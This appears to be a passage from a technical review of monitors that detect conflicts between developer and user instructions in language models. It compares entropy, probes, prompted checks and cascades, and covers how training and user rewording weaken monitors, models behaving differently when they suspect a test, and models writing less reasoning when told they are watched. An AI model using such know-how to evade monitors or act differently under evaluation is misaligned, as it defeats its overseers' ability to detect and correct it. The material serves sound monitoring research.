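|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Expected | Expected | Measured | Expected | Measured | Expected |
| Ambiguity | Measured | Expected | Partly | Expected | Partly | Expected |
| Prompt length | Expected | Expected | Partly | Measured | Measured | Measured |
| Constraint type | Partly | Measured | Measured | Expected | Built in | Expected |
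| Instruction order | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Language | Expected | Built in | Expected | Expected | Built in | Built in |
| Sampling temperature | Built in | Built in | None before the answer | None before the answer | Expected | Expected |
| Post-training | Measured | Partly | Partly | Expected | Expected | Measured |

Temperature can't affect a probe or an attention score at the end of the prompt, because the model hasn't sampled anything yet. It does affect the answer that the score is meant to predict, so a threshold chosen at one temperature may be wrong at another. Instruction order probably matters more than its row in the table suggests, since in WhoWins it often determined which instruction the model followed.

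Wording affects all eight rows. Dong and colleagues wrote ten variants of each of 541 ordinary test prompts, none with a conflict. In a pilot test, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made Qwen3 8B fail many prompts. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% when it had to get all ten variants right. Part of that drop occurs because ten prompts offer more chances to fail than one. Still, if small changes in wording affect whether a model follows a rule, they should also change any score that predicts whether it will.

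The developer's wording also affects how obedient some models are. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, an authoritative system message raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 percentage points over a plain one but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. An operator who rewrites the system message may therefore need to check the monitor again.

### Probes that learn surface patterns

The most thorough evidence that probes learn surface patterns comes from work on detecting harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, using the hidden state at the last prompt token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

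The probes missed most harmful requests in datasets they weren't trained on. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval, recognised 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. A probe on Gemma 3 27B, trained with harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions, recognised none in HarmBench and 1.2% in AdvBench. The choice of training data probably explains much of this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while the harmless training prompts, from Alpaca, are mostly commands. A probe could separate the two by grammar, and would then classify the commands in HarmBench as harmless.

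Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. High accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

GPT-4o then rewrote harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". It also rephrased the harmless versions to remove that structure. The table gives results for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

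| Model | Accuracy on the original test (%) | Harmless versions judged harmless (%) | Rephrased versions judged harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged at least 73% of the harmless versions, and most of those alarms disappeared after rephrasing. Single words also triggered false alarms, which occurred on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

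Changing the layer or the type of classifier made little difference, and neither did using a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse. On AdvBench, probes detected 46.7% of harmful requests with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 41.7% with the tuned version, so what they learned didn't depend much on the model's safety training.

Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, which goes further than their evidence. The probes were trained on only two datasets, without harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, so training didn't penalize reliance on grammar or vocabulary. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also can't show whether a probe has lost the ability to rank prompts or only needs a new threshold. The models classified harmful and harmless prompts with 96.5% to 100% accuracy when asked directly, so the information was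 available to them.

Instruction-following probes transfer poorly between types of rule, which suggests that they have the same weakness. A probe trained on the travel company's logs could learn to associate the words "plain" and "no" with requests for something other than JSON. It would then flag the traveller who wants "plain English, no jargon".

### A test that would isolate conflict

To isolate the effect of conflict, a researcher needs prompts in which the same instructions appear with and without a conflict. Crossing two kinds of rule produces such prompts, as in the table, which combines rules about format with rules about the order of the trains. The entropy values, in nats, are invented.

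| Developer's rule | User: "Plain prose, no brackets" | User: "Earliest train first" |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | Conflict, 0.30 | No conflict, 0.20 |
| Latest train first | No conflict, 0.90 | Conflict, 1.00 |

Entropy averages 0.65 in the two conflict cases and 0.55 in the other two, so conflict adds 0.10. Each instruction appears once in each group, which cancels any effect it has on its own. Replacing the JSON rule with "latest train first" adds 0.70 on average, seven times as much as conflict does. A researcher who compared only the two prompts in the prose column would conclude that conflict lowers entropy by 0.60.

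The same layout works for refusal mass, probe scores or answer length. It doesn't remove every confound, because two compatible instructions may also interact. For example, a JSON list in order of departure might be an unusual request for reasons unrelated to conflict. The researcher would need many such blocks with different rules, and several wordings of each, before attributing the average difference to conflict.

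A metadata baseline with a separate weight for each instruction would do no better than chance here, but a baseline that memorised which combinations of instructions conflict would score perfectly. The final test therefore has to use types of rule that were absent from training.

A weak baseline can make a poor probe look good. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used hidden states to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome overall was right 65.0% of the time, and guessing the most common outcome for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time. The probe beat the first baseline by 18.8 percentage points but the second by only 6.4. Asking the model what it would use was more accurate than the probe, at 87.8%. The 0.80 metadata baseline for conflicts between system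 and user serves the same purpose as the per-ingredient baseline.

Each block should also appear with the assignments reversed, so that the developer wants prose and the user wants JSON. Otherwise a detector could learn to treat brackets as a sign that the model followed the developer. The same-channel control also needs both instruction orders. If the signal rises just as much in that control, it detects contradictions in general rather than hierarchy conflicts specifically.

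The number of instructions also needs to stay fixed, because an extra instruction may itself lengthen the reasoning or raise entropy. In one experiment, Laddha and colleagues varied the number of conflicts while holding prompt length fixed for each number of instructions. They measured which instructions the model followed, but a researcher could record entropy or probe scores with the same design.

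Harmless look-alikes are the hardest examples to write. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that normally involve a protected secret and changed the higher-ranked instruction, for example to "Your password is: harmony. It is not confidential." An attacking model then rewrote harmless requests to make them look forbidden. Before any special training, GPT-5 Mini scored 79% on tasks of this kind, so the model itself mishandled about one in five. Without examples like these, a monitor's false-alarm rate can look far lower in testing than it will be in use, as the hard negatives showed for entropy along the prompt.

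Testing on a second model matters because a method can fail on one model for no obvious reason. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary use on six models. On five of them, the signal at the last prompt token was strongest in the middle or later layers. On Nemotron3-49B, it was close to chance everywhere except the first few layers, so the researchers also averaged the score over all the prompt's tokens. They built the probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts and tested it on four separate datasets, which is much harder than testing it on new prompts from the dataset used for training.

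The researcher also has to avoid picking the best layer or score after seeing the results. Laddha and colleagues wrote down their findings from Qwen 3 before computing any measure on the other two model families. They looked for later patterns in one random half of the scenarios and checked them in the other half. A study of conflict signals could fix its layer and threshold in the same way.

### How selection weakens a signal

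Users can distort a signal through their choice of wording, developers can distort it by training against it, and training can also change it unintentionally. A user normally sees only the answer, while a developer may see the signal's value and can use it thousands of times an hour. Unintended changes are easy to miss because they can happen without anyone looking at the signal.

Suppose the travel company has its model write 100 answers to travellers who want prose, scores the answers with a violation detector, and trains the model on those with low scores.

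| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the JSON rule | 40 | 10 |
| Breaks the JSON rule | 5 | 45 |

The detector gives a high score to 45 of the 50 violations, so it catches 90%. Keeping only the 45 low-scoring answers cuts the share of violations from 50% to 11%, but the detector misses all five violations that remain. If training taught the model to produce exactly this mixture, it would commit far fewer violations, while the detector's catch rate would fall from 90% to zero.

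Selecting for a low score favours cases in which the score is low despite a conflict. This can happen when a company uses the score as a training reward. It can also happen when the company picks the model version that sets off the fewest alarms, though the effect is usually smaller because there are fewer candidates.

Users can select for wording that evades a monitor without knowing that the monitor exists. Suppose 100 travellers ask for a timetable in prose every week, the model always complies, and the monitor withholds nine in ten of the resulting answers. The ten travellers who succeed keep their wording. The others try new wording the following week, with the same one-in-ten chance. By the tenth week, 65 of the 100 have found wording that works, and the monitor, though unchanged, stops only 35% of that week's violations.

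### Training models to settle conflicts

Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy could weaken several signals even if nobody trains it to suppress them. If the model learns to resolve conflicts decisively in the developer's favour, there should be less uncertainty to detect.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built a training set called VerIH from 7,192 prompts with rules that code can check. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to contradict the system message and left the other half compatible. During training, the system message included an instruction to think about how the two messages relate and to give the system message priority. The reward depended on whether the final answer obeyed the system's rule.

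The table gives scores on IHEval's conflicts, with reasoning on throughout.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Untrained, with the hint (%) | After VerIH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.08 | 34.34 | 57.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.81 | 46.48 | 63.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.65 | 47.83 | 66.04 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 71.08 | 90.96 | 92.50 |
| Phi-4 mini reasoning | 20.15 | 19.98 | 38.28 |

On Qwen3.6, the hint alone produced most of the gain, but the smaller models needed the training. Qwen3 8B's score on IHEval's multi-turn conflicts rose from 28.63% to 84.53%, although every training example was a single exchange.

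IH-Challenge trains a model against attacks that adapt to it. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it against the current version of the model being trained and revises it. Code then grades the trained model's answer. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness on conflicts between developer and user from 83% to 95%. Unsafe behaviour on general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

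If a model chooses between only two openings, its obedience rate limits its average entropy, because the average entropy over many prompts can't exceed the entropy of the average probabilities. The limit is 0.46 nats at 83% obedience, 0.20 at 95%, and 0.09 at 98.3%, GPT 5.4's score in the tests by McCauley and colleagues. It is highest at 50%, so better obedience can also raise it. Phi-4 mini's improvement from about 20% to 38% would lift it from 0.50 to 0.67. As obedience improves, a hesitation signal should therefore shrink on models that already obey most of the time, and might grow on weak ones.

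No published study appears to have measured entropy, refusal mass or probe scores on instruction conflicts before and after hierarchy training. An average over all conflicts wouldn't show whether a monitor could still detect the violations that remain after training. Training may first remove the failures in which the model is uncertain, so the remaining failures could be mostly confident mistakes and cases where the model never detected the conflict.

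Training may not shrink every signal. In the multi-turn tests, the trained model presumably noticed more of the conflicts it used to miss, and a conflict the model notices is easier to detect from its reasoning and perhaps from its hidden states. In *FLOWEDIT*, training models to keep several readings open raised entropy. The effect of training depends on what the reward favours.

Zheng and colleagues measured one expressed signal by having Claude Sonnet 4 check whether Qwen3 8B's reasoning explicitly discussed the relationship between the system and user messages. VerIH training raised the share of traces that did so from 68.06% to 91.53% on conflicts and from 65.43% to 77.88% on compatible instructions. A monitor that flagged every such discussion would have had an area under the ROC curve of 0.51 before training and 0.57 after, which is still close to useless. The model had learned to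 discuss the hierarchy in general. Flagging only traces that declare a conflict might work better.

When Zheng and colleagues made the trained model reason for longer by replacing the end of its reasoning with "wait", its scores on IHEval, which measures obedience to the instruction hierarchy, did not improve significantly. A longer trace from this model would therefore be weak evidence that it had settled the conflict correctly.

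Some training changes the parts of the model that a monitor might read. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes an earlier method, FocalLoRA, which finds attention heads that respond to instruction conflicts and then adapts them. An attention monitor that relied on the same heads would probably need a new set of heads or a new threshold afterwards, even though the developer was only trying to improve obedience.

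More general changes in training can also affect a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Both abilities make written reasoning less informative. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

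### Whether test behaviour carries over to use

Thresholds and error rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

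The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. It also reports that recent models evaded some monitors more often than earlier models when asked to.

A model that considers that it might be in a test may still act as it would in ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 that is narrower than awareness alone. Readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that estimate, an operator can't adjust a detection threshold to account for the effect.

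A benchmark prompt in which one side demands "exactly 10 sentences" and the other demands a different number must look more like a test than most customer messages do, though these audits and AISI's tests were not about format conflicts. A model that recognised the test might reason more carefully about the hierarchy than it would for a real traveller. Expressed hesitation would then look more reliable in the benchmark than it is in use. The opposite is also possible, and AISI's results don't settle which is more likely for instruction conflicts.

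According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. A travel company that mentioned its monitor in the system message could therefore shorten the reasoning traces whose length the monitor was supposed to measure.

A model may also not need to write anything about the conflict. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best among tested models. Choosing between JSON and prose is much easier than even the six-minute problems, so a trace that doesn't mention the conflict is weak evidence that the model missed it. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but an ordinary format conflict requires very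 little reasoning.

### Keeping a signal useful

The obvious defence is to keep the signal out of training. If no reward, data filter or choice of model version depends on the score, nothing selects directly for violations with low scores. But a team that keeps changing the training until a dashboard shows fewer alarms is still using the signal. This defence also doesn't address VerIH-style changes, which occur without anyone looking at the score, or travellers who keep rewording their requests.

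Combining signals helps if they miss different violations. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of violations. An alarm that goes off when either one fires would miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same violations. Entropy, reasoning length and expressed hesitation may well have their worst failures on the same cases, since all three probably depend on the model detecting the conflict while answering. Checking the answer's format doesn't depend on that, and neither does separately asking a model whether the two instructions conflict. Either would add more protection than a second measure of hesitation.

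A second signal can also show when the first has stopped working. If training halves the number of alarms from a probe, but an independent check of the answers finds as many violations as before, the probe no longer tracks violations as well as it did. This works only while the developer keeps the second signal out of training.

Recalibration means scoring fresh, labelled examples and choosing the threshold again. The operator should recalibrate after any change to the model, system message, temperature or numerical precision. A change in precision alone cut MULI's detection rate by more than half. A new threshold can correct for scores that have all shifted up or down, but not for a detector that has begun to rank harmless requests above conflicts, so the operator should also recompute the ROC area each time.

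The fresh examples can't come only from past alarms, because those omit the violations that the monitor misses. A random sample avoids this problem but may need to be very large. At the rate estimated earlier for GPT 5.4, 1.7 violations per 10,000 requests, finding 50 violations would take almost 300,000 requests.

The travel company could make its logs more useful by replaying real requests offline under different rules. A message that asks for "a quick list, earliest first" conflicts with a rule that puts the latest train first, but not with the JSON rule. The company would know which replays contained a conflict, and code could check the answers. The model would also have fewer clues that it was being tested, because real users wrote the requests. Replays of conversations with several turns would be less realistic after the first answer, because the traveller's next message was a reply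 to a different answer.

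## Cost, access and false alarms in deployment

An operator can recalibrate a monitor only if it can compute the monitor's score, which depends on who runs the model. A company hosting an open-weight model can read everything the model computes, and so can a provider such as Anthropic or Google on its own servers. A company that uses a model through a commercial API gets the text of the answer and sometimes the reasoning and a few token probabilities, but normally no hidden states.

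### What each monitor needs and when it can act

| Signal or check | What it needs | Extra computation | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy or refusal mass | Token probabilities | Almost none | Before the user sees any text |
| Average entropy of the answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Several complete answers | Several answers and a judge | After the last sample |
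| Probe on the last prompt token | Hidden states | Almost none | Before the answer |
| Probe on every token | Hidden states | Small | Partway through the answer |
| Attention to the developer's text | Attention weights | Small, if the software keeps the weights | Before the answer |
| ELCD | Hidden states of the whole answer | Up to one more pass over the conversation | After the answer |
| Answer length or expressed hesitation | Text | None | After the answer |
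| Code that checks the rule | Text | Almost none | After the answer, or at its first token for some rules |
| Asking a model about the conflict | Text | At least one more model call | While the model is answering |

OpenAI's interface gave Candogan and colleagues probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. An operator with this access can't compute the entropy exactly, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Refusal words outside the top five count as zero, but MULI seems to get much of its accuracy from differences between very small probabilities. The operator can therefore use crude versions of the entropy and refusal-probability signals, but can't run MULI.

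Access to reasoning traces also varies. Kariyappa and Suh could diagnose failures from Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces, but they reported only overall failure rates where traces were unavailable. Operators have to check the documentation for the exact model and interface. For a reasoning model, they also have to check whether the probabilities cover the start of the answer or only the start of the trace.

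For those with access to hidden states, a linear probe takes little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many.

Running a probe in deployment adds more overhead than that ratio suggests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured this overhead at Reflection AI, which makes a model called Beam. Their probe is a small recurrent network that scores every token for signs of a cyberattack, and the software released each token only after receiving its score. With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, running the probe on one of those GPUs cut output by 4.8% and raised the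 median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because the system now used 25% more GPUs.

A probe that can raise an alarm during an answer may still raise it too late. At the looser of two thresholds, the Beam probe raised its first alarm at or before the first harmful passage in 66% of harmful test sessions and after it in 28%. It raised no alarm in the other 6%.

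### False alarms in a million requests

Suppose a service handles a million requests and 1% of them are positives. If π is the share of positives, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies this to the published results for ELCD on Mistral 7B and for MULI. The last column gives the precision for a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

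| Detector | Positives | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | True alarms | False alarms | Precision (%) | Precision on a balanced set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELCD, familiar rules | Violations | 95 | 2.67 | 9,500 | 26,400 | 26 | 97 |
| ELCD, unseen rules | Violations | 95 | 16.59 | 9,500 | 164,200 | 5 | 85 |
| MULI | Toxic prompts | 42.54 | 0.1 | 4,254 | 990 | 81 | 99.8 |

MULI's precision looks by far the highest, but it is for detecting toxic prompts, and a prompt can conflict with instructions without being toxic, as when a traveller objects to JSON. MULI also misses more than half of the toxic prompts, and its false-positive rate is calculated from four or five false alarms.

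The 1% assumption favors ELCD, because ELCD's positives are violations. At the rate estimated earlier for GPT 5.4, a million requests would contain only 170 violations. With its error rates for familiar rules, ELCD would catch about 162 of them and raise about 26,700 false alarms, so one alarm in 166 would be real.

The gap between the last two columns is why a high precision-recall area on a balanced test set says little about deployment. The number of true alarms per false alarm is

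(*r* / *f*) × π / (1 − π)

For familiar rules, *r*/*f* is about 36. On a balanced set the second factor is 1, so the detector raises about 36 true alarms for each false one. When positives are 1% of the traffic, the second factor is 1/99, and the same detector raises about one true alarm for every three false ones. The area under the curve averages precision over all levels of recall, so a balanced set inflates it too. Ma and colleagues could therefore report areas above 99% for a detector whose alarms would mostly be false in use.

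An operator can correct for this without new data by taking *r* and *f* from the ROC curve and using a realistic π. At 95% recall and 1% positives, at least half the alarms are real only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.96%, and at least nine in ten are real only if it is below about 0.11%. Measuring rates that low takes a large sample of ordinary traffic. Some of the text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for the true false-positive rate still extended to 0.12%, which would mean nearly 1,200 false alarms in this example.

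The correction works only if the harmless sessions in the test resemble those in deployment. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. The same threshold flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.93% of harmless sessions from deployment data and 19.3% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that attacks models to test them. The Gray Swan figure comes from few sessions and could be far from the true rate, but the rate also differed twelvefold between the coding sessions and the deployment data.

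Long conversations make false alarms more likely. If its errors are independent, a monitor that flags 1% of harmless requests will flag about 18% of harmless twenty-request conversations. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by whole session, arguing that a single false alarm can interrupt legitimate work.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does with a flagged answer. Withholding 26,400 good answers would ruin the product, but checking them again would add less than 3% to the number of model calls.

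### Asking a model about the conflict

The main alternative to reading signals is to ask a model whether the instructions conflict, which needs only text. Kariyappa and Suh built two methods on this idea after their experiment with the English-only rule. Even when Gemma 4 no longer followed the rule, it identified both the conflicting request and its own non-compliant answer almost perfectly when asked in a separate prompt.

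Their parallel input monitor starts a second copy of the model on the same conversation while the first copy begins its answer. The second copy only decides whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If it finds no conflict, the software sends the first copy's answer. Otherwise, the software discards that answer, adds a warning after the user's message and starts again. The warning describes the conflict in general terms, because quoting the developer's rule could leak a password or a forbidden word.

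The sequential output monitor runs only after the model has finished a draft. The model then checks the draft against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if it finds a violation. This can catch realisation failures, which the input monitor can't detect because it has no access to the answer.

Kariyappa and Suh timed both methods on Gemma 4, using 96 prompts without a conflict.

| Method | Median time (seconds) | Increase (%) | 95th percentile (seconds) |
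|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 46.8 | – | 116.5 |
| Parallel input monitor | 54.8 | 17 | 125.9 |
| Sequential output monitor | 69.4 | 48 | 154.5 |

These times exclude the restart or rewrite that follows an alarm. Latency also doesn't fully reflect how much computing power the parallel method uses, since the second copy needs computing power even when it adds no delay. The two copies can share the stored computation for the conversation, which saves much of the work when the conversation is long.

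The sequential monitor reduced violations by 81% to 99% on conflicts over output rules across Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The parallel monitor reduced them somewhat less. Both were weaker against attackers who kept revising their messages after seeing the model's answers.

Part of the gain doesn't require detecting conflicts. Kariyappa and Suh also tried placing a fixed reminder of the hierarchy after every conflicting message, and this alone sharply reduced violations of output rules. A developer could add such a reminder to every request, using a few dozen extra tokens each time. The reminder was less reliable for safety rules, where it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform worse.

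The direct question detects conflicts with much lower error rates than most of the signals, though its error rates depend heavily on the model. The table shows the parallel monitor's results on output rules and extrapolates them to a million requests, assuming 1% contain a conflict.

| Model | Conflicts flagged (%) | Needless warnings without a conflict (%) | False alarms per million requests | Precision (%) |
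|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6 | 0.2 | 1,800 | 84 |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4 | 2.4 | 23,800 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2 | 12.2 | 120,800 | 8 |

Gemma 4's figure is based on a single needless warning in 541 prompts. The true rate could be about 1%, which would lower its precision to around 50%. Kariyappa and Suh had a judge remove warnings defensible as caution, so the monitor interrupted at least as often as the table shows. The conflict-free prompts came from a benchmark, whose instructions may be easier to recognise as compatible than a request for "plain English, no jargon".

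A false alarm here makes the model write one extra answer, with an unnecessary warning in the prompt. This seems to do little harm, since on prompts without a conflict, Gemma 4 passed the benchmark's checks 98.4% of the time with no monitor and 97.9% with the parallel monitor.

A monitor can also combine a question with a probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) compares prompting with probing and recommends "prompted probing" when there is spare computing power, because it needs less training data and generalises well. For instruction conflicts, the software could add a question about the conflict to the conversation and read the hidden states that follow, without generating a written reply. When computing power is limited, the study recommends probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down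 into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

### Checking the rule with code

If code can check the developer's rule, as a parser can for JSON, that check should usually come first. It takes almost no compute and works even when the model is available only through an API.

Some rules can be checked before the answer is complete. If the travel assistant's answer doesn't start with an opening brace, the software can stop it after the first character and try again. Many serving systems can also prevent the violation by restricting the model to tokens that keep the output valid.

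A parser raises almost no false alarms for broken JSON, but most of the failures it detects won't be hierarchy violations. McCauley and colleagues measured average failure rates of 15.4% for conflicts and 3.4% for control scenarios. At those rates, a million requests with 1% conflicts would produce about 1,500 failures in conflicts and 33,700 in ordinary requests. The distinction hardly matters to the travel company, which needs valid JSON in either case, but it would matter to a researcher who used the parser's alarms to estimate how often users override the developer.

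Code can also be stricter than the rule it checks. Kariyappa and Suh had a language model review the failures their checkers reported, and excluded those where the checker applied a requirement the system message hadn't clearly stated. A developer who writes both the rule and the check can avoid most of these false alarms by making the two match.

Code and models make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. In the safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved its own drafts in which it refused the user's request but quoted the protected phrase. A search for the phrase would have caught these drafts, but it would miss a paraphrase or a translation, which a model is more likely to catch.

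### Cascades

Asking a model about every request is expensive, so an operator may want a cheap signal to decide which requests deserve the question. In such a cascade, the average cost per request is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂, where *e* = π*r*₁ + (1 − π)*f*₁

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks, *e* is the share of requests that go on to the expensive check, and *r*₁ and *f*₁ are the cheap check's recall and false-positive rate.

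Suppose a probe uses 1% as much compute as a direct question, catches 95% of conflicts and flags 10% of other requests. (The probe is hypothetical, because there seems to be no published one that detects whether a conflict is present.) If 1% of requests contain a conflict, the probe flags 10.85% of all requests (*e*), and the average compute is 0.01 + 0.1085, or about 12% of what asking about every request would take.

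If the second check has GPT-5.3's error rates from the table above, the million requests produce about 9,450 true alarms. If the two checks' errors are independent, there are also about 2,400 false alarms, for a precision of 80%, compared with 29% for the direct question alone. But the errors may not be independent, since a request for "plain English, no jargon" could easily trigger a false alarm in both. In the worst case, all of the second check's 23,800 false alarms fall among the requests that the probe passes to it, so precision drops to 28% and the cascade saves money without improving accuracy.

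The first check also caps the recall of the whole system, because conflicts it misses never reach the second. Some signals that take almost no extra computation are therefore unsuitable as a first check. The models in WhoWins flagged a conflict or hedged in fewer than 3% of the replies that picked a side, so a cascade that began by searching answers for such language would miss nearly all of these conflicts. An entropy threshold low enough to catch 95% of conflicts might send so many ordinary requests to the second check that the cascade saved no computation.

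Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report enough detail to test the formula on a real system. Their classifiers are designed to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, a small language model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a classifier three times its size. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units for the two stages together. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report.

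They then replaced the small model with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The formula predicts relative compute of about 0.055, nearly eight times lower, and they report a reduction of roughly eight times. For escalated exchanges, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. They kept the probe in the final score because its scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other.

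A cascade can also use two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a probe to screen prompts for cyberattacks. The system accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. Sending more prompts eventually made the results worse.

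The savings depend on how much work follows escalation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for its own research that runs activation classifiers on every token and passes suspicious cases to increasingly expensive investigators. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

### What production probes have shown

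Probes for detecting misuse have been tested and used in deployed systems. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system alongside the existing safeguards on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a month-long trial. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% that an earlier generation of the system had refused. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, attackers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

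These results are good evidence that reading hidden states at scale is practical, but much weaker evidence that a conflict probe would be accurate.

The biggest difference is that a misuse probe enforces one policy for everybody. A request for ransomware is harmful whatever the system message contains, so the probe can learn what such requests have in common. A request for prose conflicts with the travel company's rule but with no rule in most other products. A conflict probe would therefore have to represent the relation between the request and the system message, which changes with every customer. Alfano and colleagues say their probe is limited to a fixed policy and a single model, and they name probes that users could instruct at runtime as future work. A general conflict monitor would probably need a probe of that kind.

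Anthropic's system comes closest on this point. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could disguise harmful answers with agreed code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". They therefore began judging each answer together with its prompt, which more than halved the rate of serious weaknesses per attempt. Similarly, a paragraph of prose is a violation only if the system message rules out prose. But their classifier uses the prompt to decode the answer and then applies the same policy as before, rather than taking the policy from the prompt.

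Misuse is also probably rarer than conflict. A misuse filter that stops 0.05% of traffic flags 500 requests in a million. If 1% of requests contained a conflict, a detector with 95% recall would flag 9,500 in a million, even with no false alarms. Refusing would be the wrong response to nearly all of them. The travel company, for example, wants its customers to get their train information in JSON.

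Designers of misuse filters can accept more false alarms on hard negatives, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, than designers of conflict monitors can. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives. Their chosen probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short hard negatives. That trade-off is sensible for a misuse filter because few people ask about data breaches. Hard negatives are the normal case for a conflict monitor, so its designers need to plan for the higher rate.

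Long inputs were the main difficulty for Gemini's probes. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because averaging diluted the signal, as it does with entropy. The chosen probe missed 3%. It takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, an idea adapted from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), which works because an attack is usually concentrated in one place. A conflict between a rule at the start of a conversation and a request forty messages later isn't concentrated like this unless the model connects the two and the hidden states near the request reflect that connection. Kariyappa and Suh's results on long conversations suggest that models often fail to make the connection.

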